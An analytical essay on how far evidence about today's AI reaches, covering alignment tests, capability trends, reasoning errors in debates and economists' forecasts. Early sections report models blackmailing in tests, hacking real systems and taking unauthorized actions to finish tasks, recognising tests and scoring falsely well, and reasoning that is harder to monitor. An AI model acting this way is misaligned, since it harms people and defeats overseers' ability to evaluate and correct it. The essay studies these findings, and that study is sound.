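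The training also showed how a perfect score can mislead. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of the same work, earlier models blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. However, Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and in different scenarios Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The zeros from Opus 4.5 onward are therefore much better evidence than the first ones.

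Other researchers have tested whether remedies developed on one model also work on larger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked with. This is encouraging, but a model 4.7 times larger may be only modestly more capable. Researchers would need to test a much wider range of models to find out whether the remedies still work after the sort of jump that Steinhardt described.

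Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This doesn't really contradict Kutasov and colleagues. Most of what they tried first also generalized poorly, and they found the better methods by measuring which ones generalized well. Anyone arguing from a well-behaved model therefore has reason to ask how its developers made it behave well.

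Events in the summer of 2026 support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for a test, and a faulty setup had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online. Anthropic blamed poor security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

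This misconduct is probably better evidence about future systems than the blackmail was. Nobody designed the situation to elicit it, and companies will keep rewarding AI for finishing tasks, which is the likely cause of the second fault. The missing safeguards matter less for this purpose, because safeguards limit what a model does without necessarily changing what it is willing to do.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to check such explanations. It presents a method, developed with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. If the method showed that rewarding completed tasks makes models more willing to do harm, that would be a reason to expect the problem in any later system trained the same way.

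### Models that know they are being tested

Neel Nanda, who leads a team that studies the inner workings of models, has another explanation for one of those perfect scores. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% when Anthropic tested it for misalignment because it had detected that it was being tested. He says the result made it look as if the company had "magically solved alignment".

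Sonnet 4.5 had also practiced on similar scenarios, so at least two things could have produced its score without making it trustworthy elsewhere. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily have bad intentions and may behave just as it would have otherwise, but the tester can no longer tell. This problem gets worse as models improve, because they also get better at noticing the signs of a test. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new version of Petri, its automated auditing tool, with more realistic scenarios that are harder to recognize as tests.

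Testers have also relied on the reasoning that models write out before answering. Hubinger's argument that today's misaligned models are easy to catch depends on this reasoning, because those models tended to state their bad reasons openly in it. Lindsey reports that this evidence is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

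Barak wrote in March 2026 that more capable models were also better aligned by several measures, including how well they followed their written specifications. But over roughly the same period, people became less able to see why models acted as they did. Barak considered the lack of significant scheming perhaps the most important good news in AI safety, because it lets developers use models to monitor each other. He added that if models did begin to scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment. Good alignment scores are therefore weaker evidence when people are less able to see why models act as they do, because scheming is harder to rule out.

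### How long does a limit last?

Skeptics more often rely on what present systems can't do, and these facts go out of date much faster. METR introduced its measure of time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In March of that year, the best models completed about half of the tasks that took a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

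Anyone who argued in early 2025 that AI couldn't be dangerous because it lost track of a job after an hour was relying on a limitation that lasted a few months. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, so the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast had not begun by November.

Even people who expect rapid progress find its pace hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain,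 with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, though a trend can be clear even when the latest estimate is mostly noise.

Time horizons also describe only some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A skeptic could reasonably expect poor judgment to last until developers find a good way to reward good judgment. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks too, so it would be unwise to count on this weakness lasting long.

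### How far does the evidence have to reach?

Optimists about present methods usually don't claim that tests of current models show how a superintelligence would behave, and some argue that the tests don't need to. *Alignment is not solved* argues that AI is getting close to the level of a human alignment researcher, and that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an automated researcher of human ability. On this view, today's alignment has to carry over only to that researcher, which could then help align something slightly more capable, and so on.

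Extrapolating in steps makes each extrapolation shorter but requires more of them. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, all ten succeed about 60% of the time, or about 90% of the time if the chance per step is 99%. The real chances would probably differ between steps, and people might catch a failure early and correct it. The calculation therefore shows only that inferring the next step's success from the last one's has to be very reliable if developers are going to depend on it repeatedly.

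The plan also makes it important to know how capable AI can become before present methods stop working. One participant in the discussion about GPT-4 asked whether people worried about AI would change their minds at all if they learned that the usual training from human feedback would work on an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. They should, because developers could then get trustworthy help with the next step. If the training failed somewhere below the human level, nobody could rely on the AI helpers. Another participant expected the training to fail for systems that act independently, know a lot about their own situation and have reasoning that people can't read. By those criteria, the recent evidence about tests and written reasoning is bad news, even though models' scores for good behavior have improved.

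Work by Chen and colleagues gives the plan some support. They also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours devising remedies for the same ten faults, and the AI agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can already measure, partly because an automated researcher is less dangerous when an objective score decides whether its work succeeded. Hubinger expects the hard part of alignment to begin when people can no longer check an AI's work, and at that point no such score would exist.

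Barak doesn't think AI can simply take over the research now. He expects progress to require many rounds of experiments, and points out that companies will use AI for increasingly important work, including AI research, while they wait for the results. Hubinger thinks handing most of the research over to AI is a very good plan, but he warns that developers would first have to align the automated researcher, and might have to solve some of the hard problems to do so.

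## Why do people slip back to the systems they know?

Hubinger and Barak can disagree about automated alignment researchers without confusing those systems with the models they use today. In less careful debates, people often agree to suppose a far more capable AI, then answer from their experience of a chatbot. This need not come from bias, since experimenters have produced similar mistakes in people with only a few dollars at stake. Most of these experiments used colored balls, imaginary companies or short stories, so their results apply to AI only by analogy. A few were about AI itself, and mainly tested the words people use for it.

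### A vote that matters only if the ball is blue

Economists call one of these mistakes a failure of contingent thinking. People who make it choose well when somebody points them to the cases that matter, but badly when they have to find those cases themselves. *Cognitive Limitations*, a research review by Niederle and Vespa (2023), explains it with the following task.

A jar holds 7 red balls and 3 blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random and doesn't show it to you. You belong to a committee of three that must guess its color by majority vote, and you win a prize if the committee is right. The other two members are computers. One always votes red, and the other knows the ball's color and votes for it. How should you vote?

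Most people vote red, because most of the balls are red. But there are only two cases to consider:

| Ball | Computers' votes | If you vote red | If you vote blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (70%) | Red and red | You win | You win |
| Blue (30%) | Red and blue | You lose | You win |

Your vote matters only when the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue. So voting blue wins every time, while voting red wins only 70% of the time. About 15% of participants got this right.

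Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, gave a similar task to students at New York University. Between 50% and 80% chose badly, depending on how much feedback they received. In the working version of the paper, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012), other students saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% of them failed. The researchers then asked the students who had succeeded to vote without seeing the computers' votes. These students had drawn the right conclusion from a disagreement they could see, but 79% of them failed when they had to imagine it.

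Someone who judges a superhuman planner by last week's chatbot makes much the same mistake as the people who voted red. It's true that most of the balls are red and that chatbots make silly mistakes, but both facts describe the usual situation, and the answer depends on an unusual one.

The mistake is harder to correct with AI, because nobody can show a skeptic a superintelligence the way the researchers showed students the votes. But Niederle and Vespa also describe a milder remedy. When experimenters told participants that their vote would count only if the computers disagreed, the share voting correctly rose from 15% to 54%. Esponda and Vespa report in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* that similar wording also changes people's choices in other classic problems, including auctions.

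### Is it the imagining or the uncertainty?

The voters had to imagine a disagreement and also didn't know whether it had happened. *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019) used a different task to find out how much this uncertainty matters.

You are bidding for a company that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, who knows the value and accepts any offer that at least matches it. You are a better manager, so the company is worth 50% more to you. If you offer 120, you gain 60 if the company is worth 120 to the owner and lose 90 if it is worth 20. If you offer 20, you gain 10 if it is worth 20, and otherwise the owner refuses. Unless you love risk, offering 20 is the better choice.

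The researchers gave online workers a series of these problems with different numbers. Of 188 people who faced one company of uncertain value, 20% consistently chose the best price. Another 183 people had to make the same offer for two companies, one at each possible value. The arithmetic was the same, but 42% consistently chose the best price. Of 428 people who faced one company of known value, 63% did. So about half of the drop from 63% to 20% comes from having to think about two cases, and the other half comes from not knowing which case is real.

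The workers also wrote advice for future participants. When both companies existed, 53% mentioned all four combinations of price and value, compared with 27% when only one existed. Many people who faced the uncertain company wrote about the gain of 60 and ignored the possible loss of 90.

By analogy, people may think less thoroughly about an AI that might exist than about one that does, even when both require the same reasoning. If so, describing the hypothetical AI as already built might help. But the experiment didn't test this, because both of its companies were real within the game, while a superintelligence is still imaginary even when someone describes it as real.

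People may also misjudge how they would react to news. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) compares how people change their beliefs when they receive information with how they expect to change them if they receive it. The two should match, but in a later version, Aina and colleagues report that people treat hypothetical information as less informative than information they actually receive. If this is true of AI as well, someone who says in advance that no mathematical proof by an AI would change his mind may be wrong about himself.

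### Accepting a story without believing it

Participants in these experiments had little reason to doubt the rules. But someone asked to imagine a superintelligence may think the idea is nonsense. Moral psychologists have studied readers with similar doubts.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt popularized a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who have sex once while on vacation. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that nobody is harmed. Of the 31 students they interviewed, 80% disapproved at first, and 68% still did after an interviewer had challenged their reasons. Many eventually said they couldn't explain why it was wrong. Haidt thought the judgment came from a flash of revulsion and that the students looked for reasons afterward.

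Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that students had a good reason: they didn't believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83 on average, but the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer scored 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences scored 20.

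The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer told nearly all of them that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 21 changed their verdict, but most withdrew reasons they had given. During the interview, 15 of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said afterward that they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had happened.

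These students followed the medieval rules in what they said, since they stopped contradicting the supposition. But they kept a verdict that probably depended partly on rejecting it. A skeptic who grants a superintelligence "for the sake of argument" could do the same. He might stop mentioning chatbots' mistakes but still judge the danger by them, which his opponent would have trouble noticing. A worrier could likewise grant that an imagined AI is perfectly aligned but still treat it as a threat.

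In a third study, 53 students answered surveys several weeks apart. Only 14 believed both that the siblings came to no harm and that a harmless act can't be wrong. Four of these 14 had disapproved of what the siblings did, and after further interviews just one still held the inconsistent position. Like Haidt's, the samples were small and made up entirely of students, but the results agree across three methods.

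However, disapproval might cause the disbelief. Royzman and colleagues cite work by Kurt Gray and others suggesting that people who think an act is wrong quickly infer that it must do harm. Similarly, someone convinced that fears about AI are silly might find any description of a dangerous AI hard to believe.

Readers also bring real-world knowledge into stories that have no moral content. Royzman and colleagues mention research in which people had trouble with a cat that ate carrots, even in a story where cats were vegetarians. Someone who uses chatbots every day may have similar trouble with a hypothetical AI that never makes things up.

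Implausible stories can change people's judgments too. *When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019), by Körner, Joffe and Deutsch, examined dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome, and found that people were more likely to stick to the rule when the dilemma was less plausible. The researchers considered that readers may doubt that breaking the rule would bring the promised benefit, or may resent a story that leaves them so few options. Thought experiments about superintelligence give people reason for both reactions, because they often stipulate that every obvious precaution has failed.

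### What people assume when they hear "AI"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) deals directly with AI, unlike the research on balls and siblings. The researchers asked 397 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, to rate a system on several qualities. Each person saw one of ten names for the system, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "computer program", with no further description.

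People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than an "algorithm", "machine learning" or a "sophisticated statistical model". "Computer program" also scored high on competence. The clearer difference between "artificial intelligence" and "computer program" was that people thought humans could control a program more easily. So a skeptic who calls a superintelligence "just a computer program" may make it sound easier to control without making it sound less capable. That would give the skeptic a considerable advantage in an argument about the off switch without any evidence that a superintelligence would be easier to control.

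The same participants also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, including diagnosing illnesses and spotting dangers on the road. The system's name made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to think of every system simply as "not a human". If they are right, describing an AI's ability relative to people's could make the choice of name matter less.

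In a second study, 622 people read about a system or a human manager assigning maintenance work in a factory or evaluating call-center employees. Of the six names for the system, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for fairness and trust in the call center and the worst in the factory. A word's effect can depend on the job, so one term is unlikely to be neutral in every debate.

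Langer and colleagues did this work before ChatGPT, and "AI" probably brings different things to mind now. In two studies, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, 2026) found that people consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". This suggests that "chatbot" is a poor stand-in for AI in general, although preferring a word isn't the same as having a belief about what the system can do.

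### Four explanations and a way to test them

When someone answers a question about a superhuman planner by describing a chatbot, the simplest explanation is that he didn't know which system the other speaker meant. That does happen. One of Byrnes's readers, who had treated "AI" and "AGI" as the same thing, withdrew his objection once he saw the definition.

If he did understand, he may have answered an easier question without noticing, as people do when they vote for the more common color. Laboratory experiments support this explanation best, though they weren't experiments on AI. A forecaster who assumes a transformed economy but then anchors on historical growth rates may be doing the same thing.

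People who think superintelligence is impossible probably slip back to the systems they know because of that disbelief. It is legitimate for them to reject the capability premise openly, but it causes trouble when they go along with it out of politeness, as the students in the interviews did.

A fourth explanation, motivated reasoning, is the one each side in the AI debate tends to prefer for the other's mistakes. It may well be true of some people, but participants who voted red had no reason to want a red ball, and they lost money by voting that way. So a premise shift that happens to suit the speaker is weak evidence of bias.

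People can also give the same answer about today's AI and a better future AI without making a mistake. Someone who would refuse an AI therapist however good it was hasn't slipped back to thinking about today's chatbots. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports that Simon Friis and James Riley collected 23,570 ratings of AI in 940 occupations from a sample matched to the US population. They wanted to separate objections to AI's performance, which fade as it improves, from objections of principle, which don't. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* reports Riley's warning that businesses could put people off by automating certain tasks, even if AI does them better.

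An experiment on the four explanations should therefore ask about facts, not about what people would welcome. Researchers could describe a future AI that plans far better than any human and never makes things up, then ask how likely people would be to lose control of it. Half the participants would first read about a chatbot that sent someone to a closed restaurant. Because the description rules out that fault, the story shouldn't affect their answers. If it lowered their estimates, the size of the drop would measure how far they had slipped back. Researchers could then vary the experiment:

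| Explanation | What the researchers would change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Some people read only "a highly advanced AI" instead of the full description | The story matters much less with the full description |
| An easier question | Some people get a reminder that their answer counts only if the AI is exactly as described | The reminder helps even people who find the AI believable |
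| Disbelief | Some people read a convincing account of how engineers built the AI | The account helps, mainly among people who had found the AI unbelievable |
| Motivated reasoning | Some people read about a model that blackmailed someone in a test, and the description rules that out too | The restaurant story mainly affects skeptics, and the blackmail story mainly affects worriers |

The researchers would need to ask about believability and worry some weeks before asking for estimates, so that participants didn't adjust the first answers to fit the second. Royzman and colleagues spaced out their surveys for a similar reason. The last row would still be open to dispute, because a skeptic might find the restaurant story more typical of AI as well as more welcome. Running the same test on something few people have strong feelings about, such as a new kind of elevator, would show how much people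 slip back without a motive.

More than one explanation could easily be right. In the voting task, the reminder helped about 40% of participants, but 46% still voted for the wrong color after reading it.

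## What do experts predict when a survey tells them how capable the AI is?

Some surveys describe a future AI and ask what would follow from it. The answers can't prove that respondents pictured the AI as described, but their written reasons and their answers to related questions give clues.

The most thorough survey of this kind is about the US economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate track records, and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and those willing to spend that long on forecasts may not be typical.

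### Three levels of AI

The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In outline:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Programming | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all of the jobs that take five days | Surpasses all freelance software engineers |
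| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Can help in any home or factory |

They told participants that these scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work might delay its use. AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This is more careful than most debates about AI, because it states which abilities to assume and leaves each respondent to forecast adoption.

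The premise was still fairly loose. Because AI might advance faster in some areas than in others, participants had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match. Those told to assume the rapid scenario were therefore assuming a world closer to that description than to the other two, but some of the details described could be missing.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The superforecasters were a little more doubtful about AI, giving the slow scenario 45%. That scenario already looks dated in one respect, since METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, which is more than three working days. Many freelance jobs are harder to check than METR's tasks, but AI seems to have reached this part of the slow scenario about four years early.

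### What the economists expected

The table shows the economists' median forecasts. The "overall" column is what they expected after allowing for all three scenarios.

| | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
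| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 40.0% | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% |

The 6% unemployment figure excludes people who stop looking for work, and the economists expected many to stop. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks, they expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

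The figures for work hours are the most direct evidence of how fast the economists expected AI to spread. Workers used generative AI for around 3% of their hours in 2024, and the economists expected that to reach only 24% by 2030, even in the rapid scenario. The figures exclude work that AI does alone, so a low forecast could also mean that the economists expected AI to do much of the work without people. But in that case, they would probably have forecast more unemployment than they did.

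The 3.3% growth forecast is an average from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, though Karger and colleagues call it a forecast for 2030. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. A modest figure isn't surprising, because the economists were forecasting growth in the years before AI reached the level described.

The forecast for 2045–2049 is a better test, because by then the economy would have had about fifteen years to adjust to the AI in the rapid scenario, and the AI would presumably have improved further. The median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, below the US average of 4.06% from 1951 to 1973. Some predictions in the literature are as high as 30%, but no group's median came close.

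Some experts, however, held bolder views than the median. About a quarter of the economists gave at least a 10% chance to growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if the rapid scenario happened. The median AI expert expected 5.3%, but about a quarter of them expected 10% or more.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

It seems odd that economists could give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress and still expect ordinary growth. One way to check whether the forecasts are consistent is to multiply the growth forecast for each scenario by its probability and add the results:

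0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 0.77 + 1.23 + 0.46 ≈ 2.5

This matches the overall forecast of 2.5%, but it is only a rough check. The probabilities are averages across economists, while the growth rates are medians, and combining scenarios this way works for expected values but not necessarily for medians. Karger and colleagues had also invited people who gave inconsistent answers to revise their forecasts, which would make the totals more likely to agree.

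Passing the check also doesn't show that anyone pictured the scenarios, because an economist who ignored the descriptions and answered 2.5% every time would pass perfectly.

An economist could even expect explosive growth in the rapid scenario without affecting the overall median much. Suppose she gave that scenario only a 14% chance but expected 30% growth in it, and agreed with the others about the slow and moderate scenarios. Her expected growth would be 0.77 + 1.23 + 4.2, or about 6.2%. But the survey asked for her median, the figure that growth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, and that would still be close to 2.5%.

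Quoting 2.5% as economists' forecast for a world with superhuman AI is therefore a premise shift. They gave that figure while they thought there was about a six-in-seven chance that AI would not reach the rapid scenario by 2030. The figures to quote are in the last column of the table.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Cunningham compared 14 of these forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). He concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote.

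The assumptions he lists strongly support this view, because several of the low forecasts in effect assume that AI barely improves. In a 2024 paper, Daron Acemoglu used a 2023 estimate that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, and concluded that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead assumed that AI would be able to do every task within 20 years, and their model produced growth of about 18% a year. These economists could agree about how automation works and still reach very different answers, because they make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

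Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their survey. They worked out how much of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 came from each of four sources:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
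| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty rather than disagreement between economists. Their disagreement about AI's effects (16.1%) mattered far more than their disagreement about its capabilities (0.3%). The difference was even larger for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050 (39.7% against 0.2%).

The 0.3% figure is small mainly because the economists thought the rapid scenario would change growth very little. A quarter of them gave the scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If one economist gives it 6.7%, another gives it 20%, and both expect it to raise growth by one percentage point, their overall growth expectations differ by only 0.13 points, but if both expected it to raise growth by 27 points, they would differ by about 3.6 points. The result doesn't show whether the economists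 were right to expect small effects. If they were wrong, 0.3% greatly understates how much disagreement about capabilities matters.

Karger and colleagues show the same thing with a made-up example. One forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Disagreement about capabilities then accounts for 11% of the spread, and disagreement about effects for only 3%.

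The method also misses some disagreement about capabilities. The researchers had asked for a full range of growth forecasts only overall and for the rapid scenario, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Economists disagreed a great deal about how likely those two were. A quarter gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Using the median growth forecasts, an economist who gave it 17% would expect growth of about 2.5% if the rapid scenario didn't happen, and one who gave it 60% would expect 2.2%. This difference comes entirely from their views about AI, but the calculation counts it as disagreement about the economy.

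Correcting for this probably wouldn't reverse the result. Economists' forecasts for the moderate scenario alone typically ranged from 2.2% to 3.0%, and for the rapid scenario from 2.9% to 4.5%. Both ranges are wider than the 0.3 points that come from disagreeing about slow and moderate progress.

The researchers also acknowledge that each scenario combines several abilities, including research, programming and robotics, so two people who assume the rapid scenario may picture different AI. Their disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues think this happened only to a limited extent, because participants' written reasons suggest that most of them understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

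The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, included a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey. But the economists' growth forecasts up to 2030 were almost the same as in the main survey, at 2.5% overall and 3.0% in the rapid scenario. Different people took part in the two surveys, so the higher probability may not reflect a change in opinion.

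Forecasts in LEAP also differed by profession. In the rapid scenario, the median computer scientist expected growth of 5.0% a year up to 2030, compared with 3.0% for the median economist. Both groups read the same description of the AI, so Cunningham's explanation can't easily account for the difference, unless they imagined different systems.

Cunningham and Karger's team could both be largely right, since they studied different groups. Forecasters who publish their predictions choose their own capability premises, which range from the chatbots of 2023 to machines that can do everything. The surveyed economists all worked from the same three descriptions, and most agreed that the rapid one was unlikely. Karger's team also admits that it may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations of progress, who are the most likely to disagree with economists about AI itself.

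### Did the economists picture the rapid scenario?

Many of the economists gave reasons for forecasting 3.5% growth, most often the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, adds that some pointed to the years it takes to build power plants, data centers and robot factories. The researchers had told participants to consider such delays, so mentioning them isn't a premise shift. Steven Byrnes, who thinks economics courses make people worse at thinking about AGI, might nonetheless see the forecast as proof that the economists had gone back to thinking about ordinary technology.

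The question is whether each reason would still apply if AI reached the level described:

- **Slow construction** is a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030. It is a weaker one for the late 2040s, since robots that could work in any factory would have had years to help build more factories.
- **Slow adoption** also explains less by the late 2040s. The economists themselves expected workers to use generative AI for 62% of their hours by 2050 in the rapid scenario, so they can't have been relying only on people not using it.
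- **Shortages of energy and chips** could limit how many AI systems run at once. But a severe shortage would normally make AI expensive, and the scenario says that AI can do these jobs as cheaply as people do now.
- **An aging population and falling immigration** reduce the number of workers. That should matter much less if AI and robots can do most of the work.
- **The lack of any precedent** for growth above 10% in a rich country is weak evidence here, because no rich country has ever had such AI.

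The economists had a good case for 2030 and a more doubtful one for the late 2040s. A better argument for the later period would be that a few essential jobs still need people and limit growth in the rest of the economy. An economy with extremely cheap software but too few nurses might grow only as fast as it could provide nursing. But anyone making that argument about the rapid scenario has to say which jobs those are, since the robots in that scenario can help in any home or factory.

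Some participants seem to have changed the premise. Karger and colleagues report that those who did usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than the scenarios described. The researchers find this reassuring, because people who make the same change don't add much to the disagreement. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know what the economists think the rapid scenario would do. If many of them left out the capable robots, they probably forecast lower growth than they would have under the full description.

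Their forecasts for office jobs look even stranger. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all paralegals and clerical workers. Yet the economists expected business and analytical jobs to make up about 20% of the labor force in 2050, almost exactly their share in 2025. The superforecasters expected 16%. The economists may have thought that clients and courts would insist on dealing with people, and the labor force would be smaller by then, so the same share would mean fewer jobs. But people picturing today's offices would also give this answer.

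The survey may have encouraged this by displaying historical data prominently beside the questions. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the data too heavily. A chart of growth since 1980 is a good guide to the next five years if AI progresses slowly, but not if the economy fills with machines that didn't exist when the data were collected.

The descriptions had some effect. The economists expected faster growth with better AI, and they were also less certain about it. The standard deviation of their pooled forecasts for 2025–2029, a measure of spread, was 1.5 percentage points overall and 2.0 in the rapid scenario. The most likely explanation for their forecasts is that they thought seriously about obstacles, which is the main reason the forecast for 2030 was modest, and that some of them also assumed facts about the present that the scenario should have removed.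 The survey can't show how much each contributed to the forecast for the late 2040s.

### One ability, two descriptions

AI researchers' forecasts can depend just as heavily on how a question describes the AI. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in a project led by Katja Grace. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption.

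The researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. In the survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

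Many researchers would probably give earlier dates now, but the gap of 69 years still needs explaining. Each researcher answered only one version of the question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The word "occupation" may have made people think of surgeons and judges, and of the patients and laws that keep them in their jobs, even though the survey told them to ignore adoption. The second group had also answered questions about particular occupations first, which may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to overlook when thinking about "tasks". Whatever the reason, AI experts gave very different dates for nearly the same capability. A survey that describes a capability in only one way can't show how much its answers depend on the description.

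### What if the scenario includes diffusion?

Economists can also build a model, choose numbers for capability and diffusion, and calculate the result. The calculation uses whatever capability they chose, but they can still have today's chatbots in mind when choosing the numbers.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) was written for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. It divides the economy into tasks and assumes how many of them AI can do by 2030, how often people use AI for those tasks, how much more productive AI makes the work, and how much of the work AI does without a person. The paper stresses that its three scenarios are not predictions and gives them no probabilities.

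Their growth figures are for the twelve months before the start of 2030. The last column converts their results to a five-year average for comparison with the survey, assuming that AI had added nothing to GDP by the start of 2025.

| Scenario | Share of all tasks that AI can do | How often people use it for them | Growth in the final year | Average growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 2.4% | about 2.3% |
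| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 5.4% | about 3.7% |
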